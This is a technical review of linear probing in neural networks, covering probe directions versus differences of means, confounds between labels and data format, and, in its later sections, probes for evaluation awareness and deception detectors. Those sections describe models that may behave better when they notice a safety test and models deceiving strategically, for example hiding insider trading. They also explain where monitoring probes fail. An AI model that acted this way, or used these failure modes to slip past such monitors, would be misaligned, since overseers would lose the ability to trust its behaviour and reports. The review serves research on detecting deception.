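Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes the filter's weights as S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means and S is the covariance matrix within each class. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in x₁, but x₁ and x₂ are negatively correlated within each class. The LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2), so x₂, which is uninformative on its own, gets twice the weight of x₁. The filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for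 x₁ alone. For normally distributed data with these means and covariances, accuracy rises from 93% to 99%.

Least-squares regression on the labels gives the same direction as LDA. Logistic regression also approaches this direction as the dataset grows, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. But when the training data are perfectly separable, as they usually are when there are no more examples than dimensions, the weights of a logistic regression grow without limit unless they are penalised. Their direction then depends on the penalty or, if there is none, on when training stops. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a classifier's weight vector on two- and three-dimensional data and found that the loss stayed fairly low over a considerable range of angles, so quite different directions can classify well.

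Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ|w|² on the size of the weights. The penalty replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In the distractor example this gives weights proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

| Penalty λ | Fitted direction | Angle to the pattern | Output | Correlation of the output with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | s | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 27° | 2s + d | 0.89 |
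| 9 | (10, −1) | 6° | 10s + 9d | 0.74 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | s + d | 0.71 |

As λ grows, the direction of a ridge probe moves from the filter to the difference of means, and the probe reads the signal less accurately. Independent noise of equal variance in every entry has the same effect on the best direction. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) points out that no choice of weights can cancel such noise. The best way to limit its effect is to keep the weight vector short, and the shortest vector that still reads the signal at full strength lies along the pattern.

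The covariance conversion doesn't undo the effect of a penalty. For λ = 1, the weights are (2, −1) and Σw is (3, 1), which is 18 degrees from the pattern. The conversion finds how the activations vary with the probe's output, and the penalty leaves some of the distractor in that output. Applying the conversion to the difference of means gives a larger error, since Σ(1, 0) = (2, 1) is 27 degrees from the pattern.

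The angle between the filter and the pattern also depends on the scale of each entry. If x₁ is ten times as large, so that x₁ = 10(s + d), the pattern is still along (1, 0), but the filter becomes (0.1, −1), at 84 degrees to the pattern. Pahde and colleagues prove that in unpenalised logistic regression, multiplying one entry of the activations by γ divides its weight by γ and multiplies the corresponding entry of the pattern by γ. Many researchers divide each entry by its standard deviation before fitting. To return to the model's own coordinates, they have to divide a probe's weights by these standard deviations but multiply a difference of means by them. Standardising also changes which direction a ridge penalty favours, because the penalty then applies to the rescaled weights.

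### Tests in trained networks

Pahde and colleagues tested filters and patterns in image classifiers, where they could insert the concept into the images. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin images, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated synthetic birds whose species differed in one part. They compared the same image with and without the concept to get the concept's true displacement. The difference of means was closer to these displacements than the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine separated the classes better, as the theory predicts. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the displacement used as the reference is also an average.

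A fairer test is whether the direction helps correct the network. To stop the networks from relying on the timestamp, Pahde and colleagues retrained them with a penalty on their sensitivity to the fitted direction. They measured relevance, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the output. Before retraining, 62% of VGG16's relevance fell on the timestamp. Retraining with the difference of means reduced this to 26%, while logistic regression, the best of four linear classifiers, reduced it only to 54%.

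The improvement sometimes came with lower accuracy on clean images. In ResNet18, penalising the difference of means raised accuracy from 54% to 73% on images that all had a timestamp, but lowered it from 84% to 76% on clean images. Penalising the classifiers' directions lowered clean accuracy by at most two points, but raised accuracy on the timestamped images to at most 60%.

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared a whole range of directions between filter and pattern. For a direction v of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between v·x and the label, and V the variance of v·x. They choose v to maximise

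R² · V^γ.

When γ = 0, only prediction matters, so the result is the least-squares filter. When γ = 1, R² · V is proportional to the squared covariance between v·x and the label. This covariance is largest along the difference of means, so that is the result. As γ grows further, v turns towards the first principal component. In the distractor example, the filter has R² = 1 and V = 0.5, while the pattern has R² = 0.5 and V = 2, so R² · V is larger for the pattern.

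They tested these directions on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, every training picture showed a bird on its usual background, so a classifier could learn to recognise either the bird or the background. They trained classifiers on top of a frozen vision model, DINOv2, with a penalty for relying on the background's direction, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. With γ = 0, accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one, lower than with a logistic probe's direction. Accuracy rose quickly with γ and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. In related tests with the difference of means, it was above 94% for both kinds of classifier.

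Fel and colleagues suggest that the least-squares filter falls on "quiet" coordinates, where activations hardly vary, so the penalty leaves the busy background coordinates free. Sampling error may also explain part of the gap, because they fitted the directions on 512 images in 384 dimensions. Inverting a covariance matrix estimated from so few images magnifies noise most in the quiet coordinates.

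### Detecting, steering and erasing

The right estimator depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the feature | Picks up distractors, but needs less data | Cancels distractors, given enough data like the data in use | Between the two, depending on λ |
| Steering | Changes only the target, if nothing else varies with it | May change distractors as well | Changes distractors less as λ grows |
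| Erasing | Removes all linearly readable information | Can leave information for another probe | Leaves less as λ grows |

In theory, the filter is better for detecting whether a concept is present, and Pahde and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. In language models this advantage can disappear. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training texts per concept. Methods that use the model's representations, such as the difference of means, detected concepts best. A probe cannot estimate the covariance of thousands of dimensions well from so few texts. The labels are also noisy, because the probe has to treat every token of a text about the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of that concept.

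The same benchmark also tests steering. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each steered answer for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combined the ratings so that failing on any one of them greatly lowered the overall score. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. Among methods that intervene on activations, only ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, was competitive with them. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means at both detection and steering, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that they can outperform simple baselines. A difference of means may therefore be the right direction for studying a feature even if other methods control the output better.

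Marks and Tegmark's interventions also favour the pattern, since the difference of means had a much larger effect than the logistic direction. The distractor example doesn't explain why the logistic direction had so little effect, because a step along (1, −1) changes s more than a step of equal length along (1, 0). Quiet coordinates are a better candidate, since a probe can put large weights on entries that later layers hardly use.

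The difference between the two directions is clearest when they are used to erase s. Removing the filter's component from x in the distractor example leaves both entries equal to d + s/2. The original probe now always outputs zero, but a new probe can still predict s with a correlation of 0.45. Removing the new probe's direction as well would erase s, along with everything else in the activation. Removing the component along the pattern instead leaves (0, d), which does not depend on s.

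LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, uses both directions. It measures the feature with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern:

x − (w·x)a = (s + d, d) − s(1, 0) = (d, d).

This is exactly the activation the distractor alone would produce. Fel and colleagues show that erasing linear information with a single direction works only if one subtracts along the pattern. Even then, a non-linear probe may still recover the feature.

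### When the data are confounded

These results assume that the signal and the distractor vary independently in the data used for fitting. Suppose instead that s is +1 or −1, its correlation with d is 0.9, and each entry of the activation contains independent noise of variance 1. The difference of means then points along (1.9, 0.9), and projecting the activation onto it gives 1.9s + 2.8d, plus noise. The best least-squares probe points along (2.09, 0.71) and gives 2.09s + 2.80d, plus noise. Both outputs depend more strongly on the distractor than on the signal.

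Without the noise, fitting would still find the filter (1, −1), which recovers s exactly, because the examples in which s and d differ would be enough to identify it. But converting this filter with the covariance matrix gives (1.9, 0.9) again, so the pattern would still be wrong. If s and d were equal in every example, no estimator could distinguish them.

The training data in AxBench have a confound of this kind. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote those that do not, so every method could learn to detect which model wrote a text rather than whether it contains the concept. Some test texts can reveal this problem. GPT-4o mini wrote them too, but they use a related word in a different sense, so a method that detects authorship would misclassify them as containing the concept.

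### Comparing two fitted directions

A low cosine similarity between probe directions fitted on two datasets does not imply that the model has two separate features, though researchers often take it as a sign that it does. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the filter (the probe's weight vector) has to change direction whenever the distractor does, even if the signal's direction stays the same. If the signal lies along (1, 0) in both datasets, and the distractor lies along (1, 1) in the first and (−1, 1) in the second, the filters are (1, −1) and (1, 1). These are perpendicular, although there is only one feature.

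Poor transfer between the datasets doesn't prove that there are two features either. On the second dataset, the first filter outputs s − 2d, which has a correlation of only 0.45 with s. The difference of means is (1, 0) on both datasets, and its output has a correlation of 0.71 with s on each. A high cosine between filters can also be misleading. With a distractor along (1, 1), signals along (1, 0) and (2, 1) have different patterns but the same filter direction.

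Differences of means avoid this problem but still contain sampling error. If the random part of each pair's displacement is ten times as long as the part due to the target, averaging 100 pairs makes the two parts equal in length. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the random parts of two such averages are nearly perpendicular, so the averages have a cosine of about 0.5 even though the feature is the same. With 25 pairs each, the cosine would be about 0.2. Splitting one dataset at random and fitting a direction to each half shows how high a cosine to expect from a single feature. If directions from two datasets have a cosine well below that level, there must be another explanation, but it may be a side feature that changes with the target in only one of the datasets.

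## Finding confounds between the label and other properties of the data

If a side feature correlates with the label throughout a dataset, a better estimator won't remove it, so the researcher has to look for it in the data. The easiest check uses only the texts and their labels, and the most laborious requires a new dataset.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction applies rules to premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the best explanation of some evidence. The study used 250 questions of each type, taken from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. But each type came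 from a single benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in more than the type of reasoning. LogiQA questions include a passage, ARC questions are about science, and αNLI questions have two answer options instead of four.

### Predicting the label without the model

The easiest check is a surface baseline, a classifier that predicts the label from simple properties of the text, such as its length or the words it contains, without using the model's activations. For the reasoning questions, a classifier that uses only the number of answer options can reach 67% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Questions with two options are always abduction, and for questions with four, a guess between deduction and induction is right half the time. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for this baseline, which is probably an error.

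Surface baselines have exposed a confound in research on detecting whether a model saw a given text in training. Braun, writing on benchmark contamination, cites a finding by Das and colleagues that a classifier with no access to the model does well on several standard tests of this, including WikiMIA. These tests compare texts from before and after some date, so the two sets also differ in topic and style. Braun therefore requires that, if there is no contamination, nobody who sees only the texts can tell the two sets apart better than chance.

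That requirement suits contamination, which is a fact about the model's history, but it is too strict for truth or sentiment, which a careful reader can judge from the text alone. For these targets, the baseline has to use properties too crude to reveal the target itself, but it can then miss a subtle confound. For example, counting words would not reveal that true statements about cities are more probable than false ones.

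If the baseline scores 70% and the probe 90%, the other 20 points may still come from surface properties, because activations often represent these in more detail than the baseline does. Braun instead measured how a probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, and subtracted an estimate of how much it would change because of surface differences alone. In real models, this surface part varied by up to 29 percentage points across layers, so it needed correcting. But his estimates of it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test statistic does by chance. Accounting for this uncertainty raised the p-value of his one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

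### Predicting the confound from the activations

A researcher who suspects a particular confound can train another linear probe on the same activations to predict it. If no linear probe can predict the confound, it cannot explain the original result, because a probe whose output depended on the confound would predict it. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, so a probe can usually predict the confound, but this shows only that the original probe could have used it.

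Sahoo and colleagues recommend comparing how accurately probes predict the label and the possible confound, and suspecting the confound if the accuracies are equal. In their own data, the probes for reasoning type and source benchmark both score 100%, because the two labels divide the questions in exactly the same way and the probes are therefore the same classifier. Where the labels differ, the comparison can mislead because some properties are easier to predict than others. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted the speaker with 94.5% accuracy from the activations of the speech model wav2vec2, and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that we can't tell from these accuracies which property contributes more to the activations.

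A more informative check is to see how the original probe's output varies among examples with the same label. If a truth probe gives higher scores to plausible true statements than to implausible true ones, it is responding to plausibility or to something correlated with it. This check needs no further training, but the confound must vary within each class. The reasoning questions have no such variation, because every deductive question comes from LogiQA. Sahoo and colleagues could rule out the number of options as the only cue, because a probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though both have four options. Vocabulary, topic and the reading passage remain possible explanations.

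### Control tasks with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, the correction for memorised words mentioned earlier, and called the version with random labels a control task. In its main example, tagging parts of speech, the control task gave each word the same random tag wherever it occurred. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both tagged parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. Selectivity was about 26 points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the other. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although it doesn't show whether the direction they find is the right one.

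A control task is useful only if a probe can learn its labels through the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had a model write out its reasoning, then copied the activation at one token of that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted whether the model would then answer correctly, with an average AUROC of 0.84 across 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They suspected that the probe might rely on the token's position in the reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone.

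For the control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between the activations and the labels. Probes fitted to the shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.55, so position explains little of the original result. In each split, they also put all activations from a question in either the training set or the test set. Activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, so a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the question.

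Comparing a probe with a control trained on ordinary random labels does not detect confounds. Randomising the labels breaks their link to both the target and the confound, so a probe that relies entirely on the confound will still do far better than its control. Sahoo and colleagues ran 5,000 random relabellings and found that the real probe's accuracy was significantly higher (p < 0.0002), but the result would have been just as significant if the probe had only recognised the benchmark.

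### Regressing out the confound

Regression adjustment is meant to remove confounds from the activations. It predicts each activation from the suspected confounds, subtracts the prediction, and fits the probe to what remains. Sahoo and colleagues adjusted for the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. Their probe's accuracy at classifying reasoning types fell from 100% to about 33.5%, essentially chance. They conclude that the separation between reasoning types came entirely from the format of the tasks.

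This conclusion doesn't follow, because the probe's accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Predicting an activation from its source benchmark essentially means predicting the average activation for that benchmark. Each benchmark contains only one type of reasoning, so subtracting this average also subtracts the average for that type. All three types then have practically the same mean, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use.

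If a dataset took its French, German and Chinese texts from three newspapers, one for each language, a probe would easily identify the language. Regressing out the newspaper would reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, but that wouldn't show that the model can't tell French from Chinese. Language and newspaper match on every example, so we can't tell from the data which of them the probe learned. This problem, called perfect aliasing, can also occur in datasets for truth probes. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment may have removed genuine signal, and suggest adjusting only for the number of options and the length of the response. That would preserve some of the signal, but also the differences in topic and vocabulary.

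Their other two experiments don't settle the question either. In one, they steered the model from one reasoning type towards another on questions it had previously answered wrongly. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. But the experiment used at most 15 questions, so the difference is little more than one question. With only 20 random directions, the p-value could not have been lower than 1/21, or 0.048. The steering direction was also the difference between class means, which Sahoo and colleagues themselves say reflects format. If so, we can learn little from its failure about a direction for reasoning.

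In the other experiment, they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The reasoning was closest to the intended description for 42.5% of questions, which they interpret as a sign of a largely uniform strategy. Chance would be 33.3%, with a standard error of less than two points for this many questions, so the agreement is weak but clearly above chance. It could still reflect the topics of the questions. The study therefore shows that questions from three different benchmarks can't reveal whether a model distinguishes types of reasoning, which leaves open whether Qwen3-14B does.

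Adjustment works better when the label and the confound sometimes disagree. Let y be the label and f the confound, each equally often +1 and −1, with correlation ρ between them. Suppose the activation is

x = yt + fu + noise,

where t is the target's direction and u the confound's. The difference of means then points along t + ρu. Regressing x on f gives the coefficient u + ρt, because the regression attributes to the confound whatever part of the target goes with it. Subtracting the prediction leaves

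x − f(u + ρt) = (y − ρf)t + noise.

Only the target's direction remains, but the signal along it is weaker because y − ρf has a variance of 1 − ρ². This leaves 36% of the target's variance when ρ = 0.8 and none when ρ = 1.

In the earlier example, the side feature was three times as strong as the target, with t = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3). The side feature changed in the same direction as the target in 90% of pairs, which corresponds to ρ = 0.8. The table shows the difference of means after adjusting for the confound, including when the confound is measured with random errors.

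| Measure of the confound used for adjustment | Difference of means afterwards | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2.4) | 0.38 |
| Shares half of the confound's variance | (0.68, 1.2) | 0.49 |
| Exact | (0.36, 0) | 1.00 |

Adjusting for a confound hardly improves the probe's direction when the measure of the confound is imperfect, as most are in practice. A researcher can count answer options exactly but has to approximate plausibility or tone with a score, and whatever the score misses stays in the activations. A linear adjustment also leaves any interaction between the confound and the target. A probe may therefore still work after adjustment because it uses what remains of the confound, or fail because the adjustment also removed the target.

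### Predicting activations from several features

Shen and colleagues reverse the usual direction of probing with an encoding probe, which uses ridge regression to predict activations from a set of known features. They then remove one group of features, refit the probe, and measure how much the share of unexplained variance rises. This increase is the share of variance that the removed group explains and the remaining features can't.

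When a two-valued label is the only feature, this regression gives the difference of means. Adding the confound as a second feature gives the direction in which the label changes the activations while the confound stays fixed. In the equation above, the regression with both features recovers t and u separately if ρ is not exactly 1 or −1 and f is measured without error.

A feature's contribution may be small, however, either because the feature is unimportant or because another feature explains most of the same variance. When the target is removed, the regression loses only |t|²(1 − ρ²) of explained variance, because the confound still explains the rest. For example, if t and u are both 1 for one entry of the activation and ρ is 0.9, the two features together explain a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Removing either one lowers this by only 0.19, or 5%. Under perfect aliasing, the explained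 variance doesn't fall until both are removed, and then it falls to zero. Shen and colleagues also remove features in combination, which helps to distinguish these cases.

Their results show that decodability and contribution can differ widely. In the standard wav2vec2, the speaker's identity is easier to decode than acoustic or phonetic features but contributes less than either. In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, a probe can still recognise speech sounds with some success, but removing the phonetic features barely changes how well the regression predicts the activations.

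Shen and colleagues applied the same method to the old question of whether BERT, an early transformer, represents syntax or only words. Probes can read grammatical properties from its activations, but many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so such a probe might only recognise the words. Removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even when the regression included a vector for each word, though removing the word vectors increased it more. They conclude that BERT represents some syntax beyond the words themselves.

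The word vectors only approximate what BERT encodes about a word, so some of the variance they miss may be attributed to the syntactic features. Shen and colleagues warn that a group's contribution also depends on how many features it contains and how detailed they are. The method measures variance in the activations, and a feature can affect the model's output while accounting for little of that variance. Shen and colleagues point researchers who want to keep an ordinary probe to conditional probing, which Hewitt and others proposed in 2021. It measures how much better a probe predicts the label from the activation and the confound together than from the confound alone.

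### Crossing the label with the confound

The most reliable solution is a crossed design, a dataset in which the target feature and the suspected confound vary independently, so that every combination occurs. If the combinations are equally common, ρ is zero and the difference of means lies along t without any adjustment. The dataset also reveals whether a probe relies on the confound, because such a probe misclassifies examples where the feature and the confound disagree.

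*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that a prompt is testing it. A model that notices a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes that accurately separated benchmark questions from real users' requests. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, such as a question followed by lettered options, so the probes could have been detecting the layout. Devbunova therefore crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or free-form), and read the activations at the last token of each prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

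She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against ordinary user requests, and another on all four combinations. The user requests come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Context and format | Source of the text | Probe trained on two combinations | Probe trained on all four |
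|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free-form | ShareGPT requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT requests rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, the probe with the usual training flagged 94.5% of them as evaluation. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets, so length doesn't explain this. Formal style doesn't explain it either, because the probe flagged almost none of the requests when they were rewritten in academic prose with the same layout. An early version of the benchmark rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice ones. Removing the answers raised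 this to 94–95%, so rewriting can evidently add features that affect the probe.

These numbers are good evidence that the probe responds to layout. It is less clear whether this is a mistake, because the model sees only the prompt, and a multiple-choice question with four lettered options usually is a test. Even a model that could recognize evaluations perfectly would probably classify the rewritten requests as tests, since nothing in them shows that a user wrote the original. Similarly, the first line of a MuTual dialogue is an ordinary line of conversation that counts as evaluation only because MuTual is a benchmark.

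The probe trained on all four combinations looks much better, with an error rate of only 7.2% on the rewritten requests. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. However, she tested this probe on held-out prompts from the same four combinations, and each combination has its own source or its own rewriting process. All the deployment prompts originate in ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do, so the origin of the text still predicts the context perfectly, even though format no longer does. The probe might also recognise traces of DeepSeek-V3's writing, much as the AxBench methods could learn which model wrote a text.

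The probe could reach a 7.2% error rate without isolating evaluation. If each combination forms its own cluster of activations, a linear classifier can separate the four clusters into any two groups, provided their centres don't all lie in one plane. A useful control would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and ordinary requests on one side and dialogue lines and rewritten requests on the other. If this probe did equally well, we could conclude nothing about evaluation from the low error rate. A stricter test would be to train on three combinations and test on the fourth.

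Devbunova also tested both probes on texts from outside the four combinations: 920 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. The model itself may represent them as genuine requests, since they contain no obvious sign of a test. Either way, the probe trained on all four combinations does not detect evaluations in general.

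*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on the same dataset. The models themselves first classified prompts as evaluation or deployment. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed dataset, no better than guessing. Like Devbunova's first probe, it classified almost everything in benchmark format as evaluation. The best model reached only 0.622 on the crossed dataset.

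They also tested ten Gemma models with probes built from a separate set of contrasting prompts, so the probes couldn't have learned to recognise Devbunova's four sources. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer of each model, and between 0.46 and 0.60 averaged over all layers. Choosing the best of dozens of layers by its score on the test data inflates that score, so these results suggest at most a weak signal of context that doesn't depend on format. They are also much lower than the nearly perfect scores of a probe trained on all four combinations.

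Nayan and colleagues nevertheless describe the internal representation as independent of format. They cite a probe on Gemma 2 9B Instruct whose AUROC stayed above 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 58% to 34%. But the rewrites only added a fixed passage to every prompt, such as an instruction to reply in a certain data format or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. They kept the original wording, along with any cues it contained. The test therefore shows that the probe still works when text is added, but not whether it works when evaluation prompts take on the format of deployment prompts, or the reverse.

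### Grammaticality and string probability

Some features remain detectable when researchers break their link with a confound. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, and critics have argued that language models only learn which sentences are likely. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) looked for a grammaticality direction in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The study took the difference between the mean final-layer activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at the closing punctuation mark.

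They fitted this direction to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets from BLiMP, each covering one kind of grammatical contrast. They counted a test as successful if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. The smallest model succeeded on 13% of the datasets and Qwen3-14B on 94%.

The data also allowed an unusually good negative control. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are identical until the verb, so just before it the model has seen nothing ungrammatical, although the two sentences have different labels. Probes fitted to activations at that point did no better than chance, while those fitted at the verb or at the end of the sentence often succeeded. A probe that relied on something in the opening words would have worked before the verb too.

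To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim reversed their usual relationship by fitting the probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. They then tested the probe on ordinary sentences of other kinds. A direction that tracked only probability would point the wrong way, so its accuracy on the test sentences should fall below 50%. The largest drop for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. Successful probes in the five best models had an average accuracy of about 67%, so even a three-point drop leaves most of their margin above 50%.

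This is strong evidence against the probability of the whole sentence as an explanation, but weaker evidence against how unexpected individual words are in context. The probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so sentences from the two extremes probably differ mostly in those respects. An ungrammatical sentence made of common words may still contain a word that is very unexpected in its position, and a direction that tracks such words could survive the reversal.

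Li and Kim also tested whether their direction represents how acceptable a sentence sounds in general, which depends on plausibility and other properties as well as grammar. When all the test sentences were implausible, accuracy fell by only about one point on average. They also computed directions for 26 datasets about other properties, such as plausibility, truth and emotional arousal. They subtracted from each grammaticality direction its component along either the average of these directions or the most similar one. Moving an activation along the average or most similar direction would then no longer change the probe's output. Accuracy stayed about the same after this subtraction, but fell to chance when they instead subtracted the component along an average of other grammaticality directions.

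The grammaticality direction still partly reflects other properties. Without the subtraction, probes for grammaticality succeeded in about 11% of tests on the other properties, compared with 56% of tests across different grammatical contrasts. Li and Kim interpret the direction as mostly grammaticality with some general acceptability.

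## Testing truth and lie detectors on data that separate truth from its correlates

A probe that could detect when a model knowingly says something false would let people check answers they can't judge themselves. Researchers have built many probes for this purpose. In 2026 several groups tested them on data that separate truth from the model's instructions, the probability of the text, or the beliefs of a character the model is playing.

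### What deception probes learn to predict

Many deception probes are trained with a pair of contrasting instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. The model receives the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same prompt with "deceptive" instead of "honest". In both cases the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. A logistic regression then learns to predict which prompt was used from the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. Excluding those tokens removes the part of the statement that determines whether it is true, so the probe has to use the effect of the prompt.

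Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested such probes on strategic deception, such as hiding insider trading. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these tests. The scores were impressive because the test scenarios are very different from statements about whales.

However, the training label is based on the instruction, which a model doesn't always follow. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 models write their own answers to factual questions under honest and deceptive prompts. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe did almost equally well whether or not the model had lied, with an AUROC of 1.000 for examples where it had and 0.998 for those where it had not.

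A perfect lie detector would have scored lower on these labels. Suppose the model never lies under the honest prompt and answers correctly in 41% of cases under the deceptive one. The detector would rank the 59% that are lies above every answer given under the honest prompt, but it would separate the other 41% from those answers only at chance level, so its AUROC would be 0.59 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.80. With 29% correct answers, it would be about 0.86. A score near 1 on such data is therefore evidence that the probe detects the deceptive prompt rather than lying.

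Natarajan and colleagues suggest that these probes capture an intention to deceive, which might be what a monitor should look for. But the training data don't separate that intention from the presence of the word "deceptive" in the prompt. In one of Jayabahu's controls, the inserted replies stated no answer, so none of them was a lie, yet probes could still separate the two instructions. In another, every trial had a deceptive instruction, so its presence could not help the probes. When ranking these trials by whether the model had obeyed, probes trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.607 for one wording of the instruction and 0.080 for another.

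### True and false answers under the same persona

Role-play produces false statements without an explicit instruction to lie. A model prompted with "You are a staunch flat-earther" will usually deny that the Earth is a globe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used 15 such personas to test eight earlier probes. Some personas exist in the real world, such as astrologers, while others are fictional, such as a Federation citizen from Star Trek, or historical, such as a medieval physician. Each persona came with about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered all 1,486 questions twice, once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

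In these data, every false answer follows a persona system prompt and every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could score 1 just by detecting personas. For a stricter test, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. The flat-earther persona says in one version that the Earth is flat and in the other that it is round, so the probe can distinguish them only by the reply.

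The table shows AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for seven earlier probes and a new one. The first two columns of results are averages over the 15 personas. The last three come from further tests, each of which sets truth against one suspected confound.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against compliance |
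|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
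| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438 when the persona prompt is the same for both answers. The "Did you lie?" probe falls even further. For this probe, Cooney and colleagues instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, ask it afterwards whether it lied, and read the activations at its reply. The DolusChat probe, from Cundy and Gleave, hardly changes. Its training data pair a true and a false reply to the same system prompt and question, so the probe could not learn to tell them apart by the prompt.

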